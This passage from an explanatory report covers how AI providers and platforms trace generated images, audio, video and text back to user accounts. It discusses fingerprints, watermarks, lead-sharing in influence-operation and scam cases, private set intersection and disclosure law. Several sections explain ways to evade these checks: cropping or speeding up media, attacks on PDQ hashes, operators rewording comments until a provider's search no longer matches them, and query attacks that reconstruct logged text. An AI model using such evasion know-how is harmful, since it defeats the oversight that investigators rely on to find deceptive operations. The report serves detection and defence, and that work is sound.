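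## Matching images, audio and video

Software can't recognise copies of a cartoon like the tariff group's by comparing files. A platform may compress or resize a picture when someone uploads it, and a screenshot creates a new file. The copy on X then looks the same as the one in the generation log, but the files contain different data, so their cryptographic hashes won't match. To find the copy, the provider needs a code that stays nearly the same as long as the picture does.

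### Perceptual fingerprints

Engineers call such a code a perceptual fingerprint or perceptual hash. Software computes it from the content and leaves the content unchanged. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) gives this as the main difference from a watermark. YouTube's Content ID system uses fingerprints to find copyrighted material.

Suppose the Marlow user also asks for a picture of a white farmhouse that the dam would flood. One of the simplest methods shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others. With a grid of four by four, the codes might be:

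| Version of the picture | Code | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1111 1110 1100 0000 | 0 |
| White caption added at the bottom | 1111 1110 1100 0110 | 2 |
| Mirrored | 1111 0111 0011 0000 | 6 |

The software counts the differing bits, as it does with SimHash, and accepts a match if there are few enough. With a threshold of two bits, it would match the captioned picture and miss the mirrored one. But 16 bits are too few for a large log, because if the bits were random, about one unrelated picture in 480 would also come within two bits of the original.

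Real fingerprints are longer. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image collection for training image generators, used 64-bit fingerprints from a method called pHash to remove duplicates. pHash converts an image to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels, and describes the result as a mix of light and dark wave patterns. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median and a 0 for the rest.

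In that collection, images two bits apart were visually indistinguishable copies. At four bits, the method also found copies with slightly different resolution or colours. At larger distances, it began to group copies with unrelated images that had a similar layout. For example, it could easily group a beach and a reservoir at sunset, since both have a bright top half and a dark bottom half.

### Cropping, captions and screenshots

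Ordinary compression has little effect on these codes. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested PDQ, Facebook's 256-bit fingerprint, and found that it matched resized and converted images almost perfectly but did much worse on rotated and cropped ones. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) describes a similar pattern across several methods.

Cropping disrupts matching so much because it moves everything left in the picture to a different place in the grid. *Dataset Collections* (2026) reports an experiment on 883 CT scans in which a perceptual hash recognised fewer than 9% of the scans after changes such as trimming just two voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along each axis. That result may not carry over to pictures on Facebook.

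Learned image vectors are more robust to cropping. They come from a neural network that works like the text encoders described earlier, but is trained to place a picture close to altered copies of itself. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022) introduced one such network, SSCD, and tested it on a million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which only 10,000 were true copies. According to *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022), training on edits like those people really make helps. Comparing regions of two pictures also works considerably better than comparing one vector for each whole picture.

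Vectors trained for general use are riskier because they represent what a picture shows, so they may match two different photographs of the same object. Generated images raise the same problem as comments on a single theme. If a teacher and a sockpuppet operator both ask for a white farmhouse below a dam, their pictures could have very similar vectors even though neither is a copy of the other.

The most useful measurements come from Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*. They altered images in 35 ways and searched for the originals among 98,985 references. The changes included JPEG compression at three levels, crops that kept between 30% and 90% of each side, captions, an emoji covering 30% of the picture, and simulated screenshots. They set the match threshold so that one comparison in ten million would produce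 a false match. The best copy detectors matched 75.5% of the altered images to their originals, and the general-purpose DINOv2 matched 65.0%. These are averages over mild and severe changes, so a lightly compressed picture should be easier to match than one that has lost most of its area.

With 98,985 references, a false-match rate of one in ten million gives about one false match per hundred unrelated pictures. The number of false matches grows in proportion to the size of the log, as it does for text, so a log of a billion images would give about a hundred false matches for each unrelated picture. Checking each candidate by lining up its details with the original did not improve detection at the same false-match rate.

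The test images were product photographs, and most false matches came from near-copies in the catalogue. Political memes might also cause false matches, since many people put different captions on the same picture. Starting from a suspicious account would avoid most of these errors, as it does with text.

None of these tests involved someone trying to defeat the search. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite earlier attacks that altered images so that PDQ no longer matched them, and others that made unrelated images match. A skilled enough operator could therefore hide a picture from the search, or make it seem to come from someone else's account.

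### Sound and moving pictures

Audio fingerprinting has to match short excerpts to longer recordings. One common method records the pitch and time of the strongest peaks in a sound. Suppose peaks at 2, 5 and 9 seconds in a posted clip match peaks at 25, 28 and 32 seconds in a logged recording. The time difference is 23 seconds for each pair, which suggests that the post is an excerpt starting 23 seconds into the logged recording. If the matches were due to chance, the differences would usually vary.

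Changing the speed upsets this calculation. Speeding a clip up by 25% moves peaks that were ten seconds apart to eight seconds apart. Audible Magic, a company that identifies music and video for platforms, reports that a significant number of the altered recordings it sees have changed by 20% or more. Among those, speeding up is about four times as common as slowing down. Audible Magic sells a product for recognising such recordings, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

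Video matching can reuse image fingerprints. A method called vPDQ takes one frame per second and gives each frame a PDQ code. It then calculates the share of the post's frames whose codes are within 31 bits of the code for a frame in the reference video. If 15 of a post's 20 frames match, the score is 75%.

This score is misleading when a generated clip makes up only a small part of a post. A Stop News video, for example, could include clips from many generations, and a five-second clip in a one-minute video would score about 8%, even if nobody had altered it. The provider could instead calculate the share of the *logged* frames that appear in the post, which would be 100% in this example. It could also check that the matching frames are in the same order. In a 2023 competition, the best methods for finding copied segments compared learned vectors frame by frame and then lined up the matches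 in time.

### Tracing videos to Sora

OpenAI has described its own search tools for media only briefly. Its *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers a video generator, lists a reverse video search tool to help the company's investigators judge "with high confidence" whether Sora created a video. The company's *Launching Sora responsibly* (September 2025) described internal reverse-image and audio search tools that could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy", and its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) repeated this.

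OpenAI gave no error rate for these tools in either statement or in its system cards. The 2024 card's figures for deceptive election content, 98.23% recall and 88.80% precision, describe a filter that blocks videos before the user receives them, not the search tools. The table in OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) also covers blocking. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how many false matches the search tools would produce if OpenAI used them on a whole platform's videos.

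It is also unclear whether the tools identified accounts. The statements mention tracing videos to Sora, which would be enough to show a platform that a video was AI-generated. If the tools searched stored videos, as "reverse-image search" suggests, a match should also have identified the user who made the video.

OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. People can still post videos they downloaded before then, and OpenAI can trace these by searching its records only if it kept the videos or their fingerprints.

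### Metadata, watermarks and log matches

Someone who finds the farmhouse picture on Facebook can look for its origin without access to any log. The file may still carry a signed metadata record that follows an industry standard called C2PA. The record can include which tool made the picture and when, and the signature shows who issued the record. If the time survives, the provider could search a few minutes of its log instead of a whole month.

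But metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes. To address this, the company added Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API in May 2026. The watermark is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, but it provides less information than the metadata.

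OpenAI also released a public tool that checks an uploaded image for both signals, and in July it extended the tool and the watermark to audio. Either signal is enough for a positive result. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because the image may have lost them or come from an older product that didn't add them.

According to OpenAI, a positive result means that one of its tools generated or exported the content, but does not identify who created it or why. As with text watermarks, the content could be a real photograph of the valley that a resident had only asked ChatGPT to brighten.

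Watermarks can also fail after simple edits. EBU Spotlight describes a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. In tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, cutting an image to half its width and height reduced detection of several openly available watermarks to chance.

A watermark could in principle carry an account number, but this is harder than marking the provider because the investigator has to read the entire number correctly. After ordinary JPEG compression, one setting of the PixelSeal watermark kept 98.8% of its bits, but all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of images. Someone who already knew which code to expect could still confirm it every time. TrustMark, an error-correcting watermark, recovered every code after the same compression, but its detector reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked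 images, depending on the version.

Watermarks and fingerprints miss different copies, so it makes sense to use both. In one comparison, the two together found 69% of the altered images. The two can also interfere with each other. With one standard fingerprinting method, adding a watermark changed the fingerprints of 62.0% of images so much that they no longer matched their originals. A provider should therefore compute the fingerprint from the watermarked image that the user receives.

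If the provider finds the farmhouse picture in its log, it also finds the account, the request and any other pictures the user made. It doesn't have to keep the pictures to make the match. It could delete each one and store its 32-byte PDQ code with an account number, much as the EU's Code of Practice allows with its optional fingerprinting. Storing the codes would still raise privacy problems, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from them.

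### Voice and music generators

Some music companies already register fingerprints when a user creates a song. Audible Magic (2025) announced that it would fingerprint tracks from the music generator Udio as they are generated and build a database of the fingerprints. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio and Audible Magic team up to tackle rights management*, the purpose is to let streaming services and distributors identify Udio's tracks and apply licensing rules. A streaming service could therefore recognise a Udio song without asking Udio, but the announcement does not mention tracing songs to users.

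Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025) reported that under a settlement with Universal Music, users' creations would stay in Udio's app, so fewer Udio songs should have appeared elsewhere since then. Udio's competitor Suno uses Audible Magic to screen the recordings that users upload. In August 2026, Shulman wrote in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that Suno would adopt watermarks and fingerprints for its own songs in the following weeks.

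ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, makes the clearest claims about tracing content to accounts. Its *In focus* distinguishes recognising AI audio from tracing it to a user, and claims that the company does both. On an earlier safety page, the company also promised to trace audio to the originating account, and said that users had to verify their billing details before cloning a voice. At least one case is public. In January 2024, a fake recording of Joe Biden urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs—valued at $1.1 billion—to ban account* that ElevenLabs had banned an account over it.

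The company's current watermark cannot have helped in that case, since ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* states that no audio from before June 2026 carries it. Fletcher announced the watermark in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, where he wrote that the company's systems were "already designed" to trace content to users. He added that each file gets a unique pattern, but did not claim that the pattern identifies the account.

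ElevenLabs also has a public detector that looks for the watermark and, if it finds none, uses a classifier that judges how the audio sounds. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* reports 99% precision and 80% recall for the classifier on unmodified files. Those figures measure how well it recognises ElevenLabs audio. None of these statements gives an error rate for tracing a clip to an account, and the company has not explained how the tracing works.

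People who use a voice generator often type the script, so the provider could transcribe a suspicious recording and search its log for the same text. This could work even on a recorded phone call, where noise and poor sound quality might defeat an audio fingerprint. A short script would still be as hard to match reliably as any other short text.

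## How leads and match queries pass between providers and platforms

Often one company holds the post and another holds the log, so a search can't begin until someone passes a lead between them. A lead is information from outside that starts or redirects an investigation.

For the Marlow comments, either Facebook or the provider could send the other a lead. Facebook could send the text of a suspicious comment, a link to it, or the name of the account that posted it. The provider can search its log for the text, or copy the text from the link first if the comment is still up. An account name helps only if the user mentioned it to the chatbot, perhaps while asking for a profile biography. If Facebook sent an email address, the provider might be able to identify the customer without comparing any text.

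In the other direction, the provider could send Facebook all seven comments. Facebook could then search its records, including comments in private groups that the provider can't see. The provider could also send the customer's email address, and Facebook could check whether anyone has used it to register accounts. A journalist or academic who has collected the comments could send them to either company.

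### A lead from Meta: No Bell

No Bell is unusually well documented because both companies have described it. OpenAI published its account in February 2026, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 11 March as the date of Meta's account.

Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that started in August 2025 and posed as local news sources in countries including Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Meta acted against 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages. About 30,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the network had spent around $7,000 on ads. Meta noticed that the network's profile photos, branding and ads included AI-generated material, and shared its findings with OpenAI, which investigated independently.

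OpenAI found a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, whose writing had appeared on some of the Facebook Pages, and Meta banned those Pages. The ChatGPT account also contained evidence Facebook probably didn't have. The user pasted Russian instructions from a supposed manager, with detailed feedback on drafts, and said that an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize was meant to antagonize Donald Trump's team.

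The longer articles led OpenAI to African news websites and to an author called "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 articles. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. A photograph said to show him also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Meta had separately noticed opinion articles with invented authors.

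Neither company has disclosed what Meta sent, so it is unclear how much text matching contributed. If Meta sent posts and OpenAI searched its log for them, matching may have identified the user. If Meta sent an email or IP address, OpenAI could have found the account first and compared the text afterwards. If Meta also sent a list of Pages, OpenAI's matches would have confirmed Meta's suspicions about those Pages without finding any new Pages.

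OpenAI reported that Meta had banned the Pages but didn't say whether this happened before or after OpenAI linked them to the user. It also didn't say how many Pages had matching text or mention sending anything back to Meta. It described one Page with about 3,000 followers and three new ones with almost none, so its matches may have covered only a small part of the network that Meta removed.

A platform's lead can also expose activity on its competitors' services. OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta. The users generated comments for and against US tariffs. OpenAI found their content on X and Bluesky and didn't mention any posts on Facebook or Instagram.

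### A lead from OpenAI: the Burke Institute

In the Burke Institute case, information went the other way, from OpenAI to Meta. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) states that the company found the network after reviewing this information. Meta then removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts.

OpenAI had reported generated posts on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, but not on Instagram. Meta found invented analysts, journalists and former government employees on Instagram, with AI-generated profile photos and videos of the same nonexistent people talking to the camera. Meta also noted that the network was active on TikTok and YouTube. It didn't explain how OpenAI's information led it to the Instagram accounts, but a platform can use login and payment records to find other accounts run by the same people. Meta could see that the network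 had spent about $6,400 on ads, partly in Guatemalan quetzales. The network's Pages had only about 200 followers, as did its Instagram accounts.

OpenAI's published account of the case doesn't mention sharing anything with Meta. The lead may have included generated text, links to posts or account details.

Meta has been even less specific about a network it attributed to the Pakistani military's public relations wing. Its investigation began with information from an unnamed "industry peer". The peer could have been an AI provider, since the operators used language models to write in English and Urdu, but it could equally have been another social platform. In a third case, Meta found that an Israeli influence-for-hire operation had used an AI company's API to write comments automatically. Meta didn't name the AI company or say whether it had contacted that company.

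### Storm-2035 and other public leads

OpenAI's investigation of Storm-2035 in August 2024 started from public information. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation*, it "benefited from" a report that Microsoft had published the week before. OpenAI's account does not mention a private referral from Microsoft.

Microsoft had identified some of the websites used by the operation STORM-2035. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that OpenAI then connected ChatGPT accounts to articles on five websites and to comments by more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. A website is a good starting point for matching because the provider can download its articles, which are long enough to match reliably, and search the log for them. OpenAI did not confirm that it used this method. It shared its own findings with others, including Meta.

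Published information can be useful long after the first ban. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five more ChatGPT accounts that generated tweets and articles. These appeared on sites and social media accounts already publicly linked to Storm-2035 or to another Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. By June 2025 Storm-2035 had returned again. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the operators asked in Persian for batches of short comments, which then appeared on X under the names of supposed local residents.

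Meta's published reports have also provided leads. OpenAI began its 2024 investigation of Stop News after reviewing a list of "off-platform indicators" in one of these reports. Such lists usually contain website addresses and other traces of an operation outside the publisher's own platform. Operators can also read the reports and abandon any website or account named in them.

Outside researchers can provide posts that are no longer online. When Meta removes an influence network, it gives vetted researchers access to the network's formerly public content through a secure archive. If the Marlow comments ended up there, a researcher could send them to a provider months after Facebook had deleted them, though by then the provider might have deleted its own copies.

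### The Cambodian scam centre

Scams can involve even more companies. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (August 2025) described how Meta, WhatsApp and OpenAI disrupted attempts by a scam centre in Cambodia. The scams included payments for fake likes, cryptocurrency investments and a pyramid scheme based on renting scooters.

In one scheme, scammers used ChatGPT to write a text message with a link to a WhatsApp chat. They soon moved the target to Telegram and told them to like videos on TikTok. They then said how much money the target had supposedly earned and asked for a deposit into a cryptocurrency account. Meta wrote that scammers often move people between services so that each company sees only a small part of the scam.

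WhatsApp can see especially little because it encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. It has some account data and the messages that users report, but it can't search every chat for text from ChatGPT. The AI provider may see more of the conversation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers who pasted in messages that appeared to come from their targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation in the voice of a fake investment expert.

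The companies haven't disclosed who sent the first lead about the scam centre or what it contained. OpenAI wrote only that it and Meta had each shared information that contributed to further investigation and enforcement. OpenAI also reported that after WhatsApp banned some fake investment groups connected to an operation probably based in Cambodia, the scammers began generating messages that blamed the bans on false reports from a competitor. A provider can therefore sometimes see how operators react to a platform's decision, which could help the platform recognise them when they return.

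In a later case, OpenAI followed a lead from WhatsApp to a network probably based around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes users who kept records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts. Some of the people sending the scam messages may have been victims of trafficking. OpenAI shared indicators from the case with other companies and the authorities. Matching logs against posts would probably never have uncovered the debt records, because nobody meant to publish them.

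### Forms of exchange

The private leads in these cases appear to have been individual referrals, in which one company tells another about a particular network. Companies can also exchange information in bulk or let others search their records:

| Form of exchange | What it can match | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Individual referral | Whatever the sender includes, such as post text, links or account details | Information about a few accounts, and the fact that someone is investigating them |
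| Shared indicator list | Web addresses, account names and other identifiers | The full list, to everyone who receives it |
| Hash list | Exact copies of text, or close copies of images if the hashes are perceptual | The number of entries, and any entry that a recipient already has or can guess |
| Search service run by the provider | Copies, edited text and possibly reworded text | The submitted post to the provider, and the answer to whoever submitted it |

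A referral is slow because people have to prepare and read it, but unlike a list of hashes, it can include the reasons for suspicion. For example, Facebook could explain that the seven Marlow accounts all logged in from one phone.

Indicator lists are easier to use at scale. Meta uses GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, to publish indicators from influence operations. It also belongs to Lantern, a program through which technology companies exchange signals about child safety violations. Between March 2025 and its report a year later, Meta used Lantern to share more than 5,500 web addresses connected to "nudify" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. These addresses reveal nothing about the people who used the apps, but a list of generated comments would be much more sensitive because it would contain text from users' chats.

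Meta also runs ThreatExchange, a service that lets organizations share threat data with members they choose. Its support for text similarity is limited. Meta's open-source software for ThreatExchange includes a signal type for raw text, which it normalises and compares by edit distance. This comparison could find the Marlow comment after a small change, but with a threshold of 0.95 it would miss the version with "households", which scores 0.93. It doesn't search by meaning, so it would miss a complete rewrite.

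This method requires the sender to share the text in readable form. A cryptographic hash would hide the words but also remove the similarity that edit distance measures. An optional extension uses TLSH, a hash that produces similar codes for similar data, but it is poorly suited to very short comments. Meta and OpenAI don't mention ThreatExchange in their accounts of the cases above.

### Matching without sharing the lists

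Hashes protect short posts less than they seem to. Nobody can practically turn a SHA-256 hash back into the original text, but anyone who has the hash can hash a guess and check whether it matches. Combining 1,000 plausible openings for a comment about the dam with 1,000 middles and 1,000 endings makes a billion comments, which a good graphics card can hash in about a second. "Stop the Marlow dam" would be easy to find this way. The full 25-word comment would be much harder to guess, although once it is public, anyone can copy and hash it.

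Private set intersection is a way for two companies to find the entries that their lists have in common without revealing the others. One well-known version works like this:

1. Both companies normalise their texts and use the same formula to turn each text into a number.
2. Each company chooses a secret number, uses it to scramble its own list, and sends the scrambled list to the other.
3. Each company scrambles the list it received again, using its own secret.
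4. The companies compare the results. Entries that both of them had now have the same value, and the rest look random.

This works because the order of the two scramblings doesn't matter. As a small example, suppose the companies scramble a number by raising it to the power of their secret, dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder. The Marlow comment becomes 5, the provider's secret is 3, and Facebook's is 7. The provider calculates 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. Facebook then calculates 10⁷, which leaves 14. If Facebook goes first, 5⁷ leaves 17, and the provider's 17³ also leaves 14. In general,

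(*x*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*x*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup>

With numbers this small, Facebook could easily work out the provider's secret by trying every possibility. Real systems use numbers so large that this isn't feasible.

Neither company can test guesses on its own afterwards, as it could with an ordinary hash list, because it would need the other's secret. Either company could still cheat by adding guesses to its list before the exchange, but limiting the length of each list makes this harder. In this version, each company also learns how many entries are on the other's list.

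The method works well with hashes because it checks only whether two entries are identical. Like an ordinary hash lookup, it therefore misses a match if one word of the text has changed.

The companies could find edited copies by exchanging the band codes from a MinHash index. With 20 bands, two versions of the Marlow comment that differ by one word would almost certainly share at least one code. But a list of a million posts would have 20 million entries, and some shared codes would come from unrelated comments with similar phrasing. The companies would have to look at the texts to identify these false matches, which would reveal material the method was supposed to hide.

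They could avoid that by calculating the similarity scores on encrypted data. Matching seven generated comments against a million posts could take up to seven million encrypted comparisons, each far slower than an ordinary one. Semantic retrieval would be slower still, because every comparison involves vectors of hundreds of numbers.

A referral is simpler for seven comments from an account the provider has already banned, and it puts few other people's chats at risk. Private set intersection makes more sense for comparing large lists that include many innocent users, but the overhead of fuzzy matching is also hardest to manage with such lists.

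### The risks of a search service

If the provider runs the search itself, it never has to share its log. Facebook submits the Marlow comment, and the provider can search for it using any method, including semantic retrieval. The main danger is that someone could use the answers to learn what is in the log.

If the service returned a similarity score based on which words appear in which positions, someone trying to reconstruct a 25-word comment could work on one word at a time. They could test 1,000 words in the first position, keep the one that raised the score most, and repeat this for each remaining position. This would take at most 25,000 queries if the right words were among the candidates. Guessing the whole comment at once could take 1,000²⁵ attempts.

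The yes-or-no answers that Krishna and colleagues proposed would slow this attack but not prevent it. If the service accepts close matches, a guess only has to be roughly right. Hiding the account name also doesn't help much when the text itself identifies someone, as a resignation letter does.

An influence operator could also misuse the service. The operator would keep rewording a comment and checking it against the log until it no longer matched, and then post it on Facebook.

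The provider could accept only links to public posts and collect the text itself. This would prevent people from submitting private messages, but they could still publish a guess and then submit the link. The other limits Krishna and colleagues proposed, on who may search and how often, would work better, especially if the provider also recorded each query. Even trusted investigators would reveal to the provider which accounts a platform distrusts, and the people who wrote the submitted posts may never have used the provider's model.

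### Disclosure rules in the US and EU

In the United States, the main federal restriction is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It generally prohibits companies that offer communication or remote storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications. Exceptions apply if, for example, the sender consents or the disclosure is necessary to protect the company's rights or property. A company may generally give other account records to another private company, but giving them to the government requires legal process or an exception.

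Facebook can therefore send the provider a public comment about the dam and, as far as this law is concerned, the account's registration details. It has much less freedom to send private messages. How the Act applies to chatbot conversations is less settled, since Congress passed it long before such services existed. If the Act covers them, the provider would need an exception to send Facebook the six comments that Facebook hadn't found. Companies also have to follow their own privacy policies, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice.

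The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies more broadly. An account name, an IP address or even a public post can be personal data if it relates to an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to share such data. In abuse investigations, this would often be the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. It must also limit the data to what the investigation needs. Sending data from the EU to the United States requires a further legal basis.

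The regulation gives political opinions extra protection. One exception covers opinions that people have clearly made public themselves, such as a resident's comment under the newspaper's story, but it wouldn't cover a private chat in which the resident asked for help writing that comment. If a provider gave Facebook a list of everyone whose chats resembled posts against the dam, the list would in effect identify the dam's opponents. Replacing the text with hashes wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because Facebook could hash the posts on its site and link any match to the person who posted it.

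Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, and to give qualifying researchers access to public data. Neither duty gives platforms general permission to exchange users' records with AI providers.

Under both systems, Facebook could more easily justify sending seven suspicious comments and its reasons for distrusting the accounts than sending everything people had written about the dam. But a referral covers only accounts the sender has already noticed. If all seven sockpuppets looked ordinary to Facebook and the request looked ordinary to the provider, neither company would have a reason to contact the other.

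## What a match adds to signals from requests alone

Searching for matches takes work and can expose innocent people's chats, so it is worth doing only if investigators learn something that they couldn't get from the provider's own records. Those records can already look bad. For the Marlow dam, the provider might see a request for seven local voices from someone who connects through a VPN and writes in another language. A match helps with five questions that these request-only signals mostly leave open:

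| Question | From the requests alone | After finding the comments on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Did the content appear in public? | Unknown, unless the user mentions it | Yes, for each comment that investigators find |
| Which accounts posted it? | Only accounts that the user names | The seven accounts under the newspaper's story |
| What identity did they claim? | The voices that the user asked for | The names, photos and biographies that readers saw |
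| Who worked together? | Other users of the same model with similar requests | Seven accounts that drew on one batch |
| Who saw it? | The audience that the user had in mind | Views, replies and follower counts, where the platform displays them |

Some of the answers in the last column are weaker than they look. Seven accounts that drew on one batch could still have seven owners, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish those from residents from those posted by the operator's other accounts.

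### Four users with the same request

Suppose a novelist, a campaign office, a marketing firm and an influence operator all ask for the same seven comments.

The novelist's comments go into a manuscript, so a search of Facebook finds nothing. An empty result gives the provider no reason to look further, though it doesn't prove that she is harmless. If a reader later quotes a passage from the book on Facebook, the provider can trace the match to a novel published under her name.

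The campaign office is harder to tell apart from the operator, because in both cases seven accounts publicly post comments from one batch. The office's staff email the comments to seven supporters, who post them under their own names. The difference is that these supporters are real people who oppose the dam, but no one can establish that from the log or the text. Facebook may be able to, if the accounts are years old and their owners log in from seven different homes.

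A marketing firm might write for the dam company's own Facebook Page, where readers can see who is speaking, or it might sell sockpuppets, so knowing that a customer is a business doesn't rule out deception. OpenAI thought Stop News looked like the work of a marketing company, and the data center comments probably came from a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

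In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who ask for batches of local comments, 50 run sockpuppets, so the requests alone give the provider a 5% chance that any given user is an operator. A match search finds comments posted under several names for 45 of the operators, and also for 50 campaign offices with real supporters. The chance rises to 47% for these 95 users, but banning them all would still hit more campaign offices than operators. If Facebook then finds shared logins behind 36 of the operators and one of the campaign offices, 36 of the 37 remaining suspects are operators.

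### Fish Food

Among the published cases, text matching is most informative in Fish Food. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, whose main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The users typically wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of this text appeared openly on Rybar's website and social media accounts.

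The requests were incriminating enough that OpenAI could probably have justified a ban without finding any posts. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could offer clients, including running X and Telegram accounts and a network of amplifiers. Another request was to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events as well as online work. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

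OpenAI learned which accounts were publishing the user's English comments by searching for copies, since the plans didn't identify them. It found the comments on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar and appeared to be in different parts of the world. In one case, the user pasted a REST Media article accusing Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for a set of comments about it. Three of the comments then appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to that article, so the posts matched the request in both wording and subject.

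The batch of seven tweets is the most informative. One prompt produced all seven, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57.

On X, these tweets would have looked like separate remarks from six accounts. The log shows that all six came from one reply to one user. Six word-for-word copies are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the text must have somehow got from that user to the six accounts, which is good evidence of coordination. The seventh tweet may never have been posted, or someone may have deleted or reworded it before OpenAI looked.

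The view counts also show how little the provider can learn about reach from a request. The account behind the most-viewed tweet had over 600,000 followers on 26 January 2026, and the account behind the least-viewed one had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of a model, which is reasonable because a model wrote all the tweets. But follower counts don't fully explain the difference, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views. The wording also differed, and six tweets are too few to separate its effect from that of the account.

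OpenAI could not confirm how the text got from ChatGPT to the accounts. Several explanations fit what it found:

- The ChatGPT user ran all six accounts.
- The user sent the tweets to colleagues or clients, who ran the accounts.
- Somebody shared the tweets in a private channel, and sympathisers copied them.
- Rybar paid the owners of established accounts to post them.

The list of services doesn't settle it, because it includes both running accounts and supplying amplifiers. A private message, a shared document or a payment between the chat and the tweet would leave no trace in OpenAI's log or on X's public pages. X could narrow the possibilities by checking whether one device had logged in to all six accounts, but OpenAI doesn't mention any login data from X in its description of the case.

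### Matched posts that few people saw

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 looked much more impressive in the log than on X.

The users behind the campaign that OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Their work report on Facebook described combining unpaid posts with ads and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. An analyst who saw only this material might have expected a large and effective operation. The matched posts that OpenAI displayed were on X, from accounts it considered likely inauthentic. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

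The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. Its users also asked for content in Italian, Japanese and Traditional Chinese, which suggests they wanted an international audience. OpenAI matched text and images to posts on X, most of which had little or no visible engagement.

Without matches, a provider can count only how much each user generates. By that measure, someone who generates 500 comments that nobody reads looks worse than someone who generates seven tweets, one of which gets 150,000 views. Matching posts lets investigators also consider reach, which helps them better decide which case to take first.

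The log still adds information that readers couldn't have learned from the posts. The Tech and Tariffs users asked for cartoons that showed only Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping and any imagery of China. A cartoon of Trump is ordinary political satire, but the instruction suggests whose interests the cartoons served.

### Checking what operators claim

Users sometimes describe their own results to the model, and investigators can check those descriptions against public evidence even without generated text to match. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two operations where this mattered: Dark Clark, run from Russia, and Bogus Bylines, run from Iran.

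Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors. In one report, they claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to KJZZ, the Peruvian outlet Extra had reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

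The press reports confirm that the event happened and that a politician reacted, but they don't establish who arranged it. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* quotes OpenAI as finding that the operators also asked its models to identify incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. An operator could therefore have read about the event and claimed it in a report. A draft of the email to the schools, logged before the event, would be much stronger evidence that the operators arranged it.

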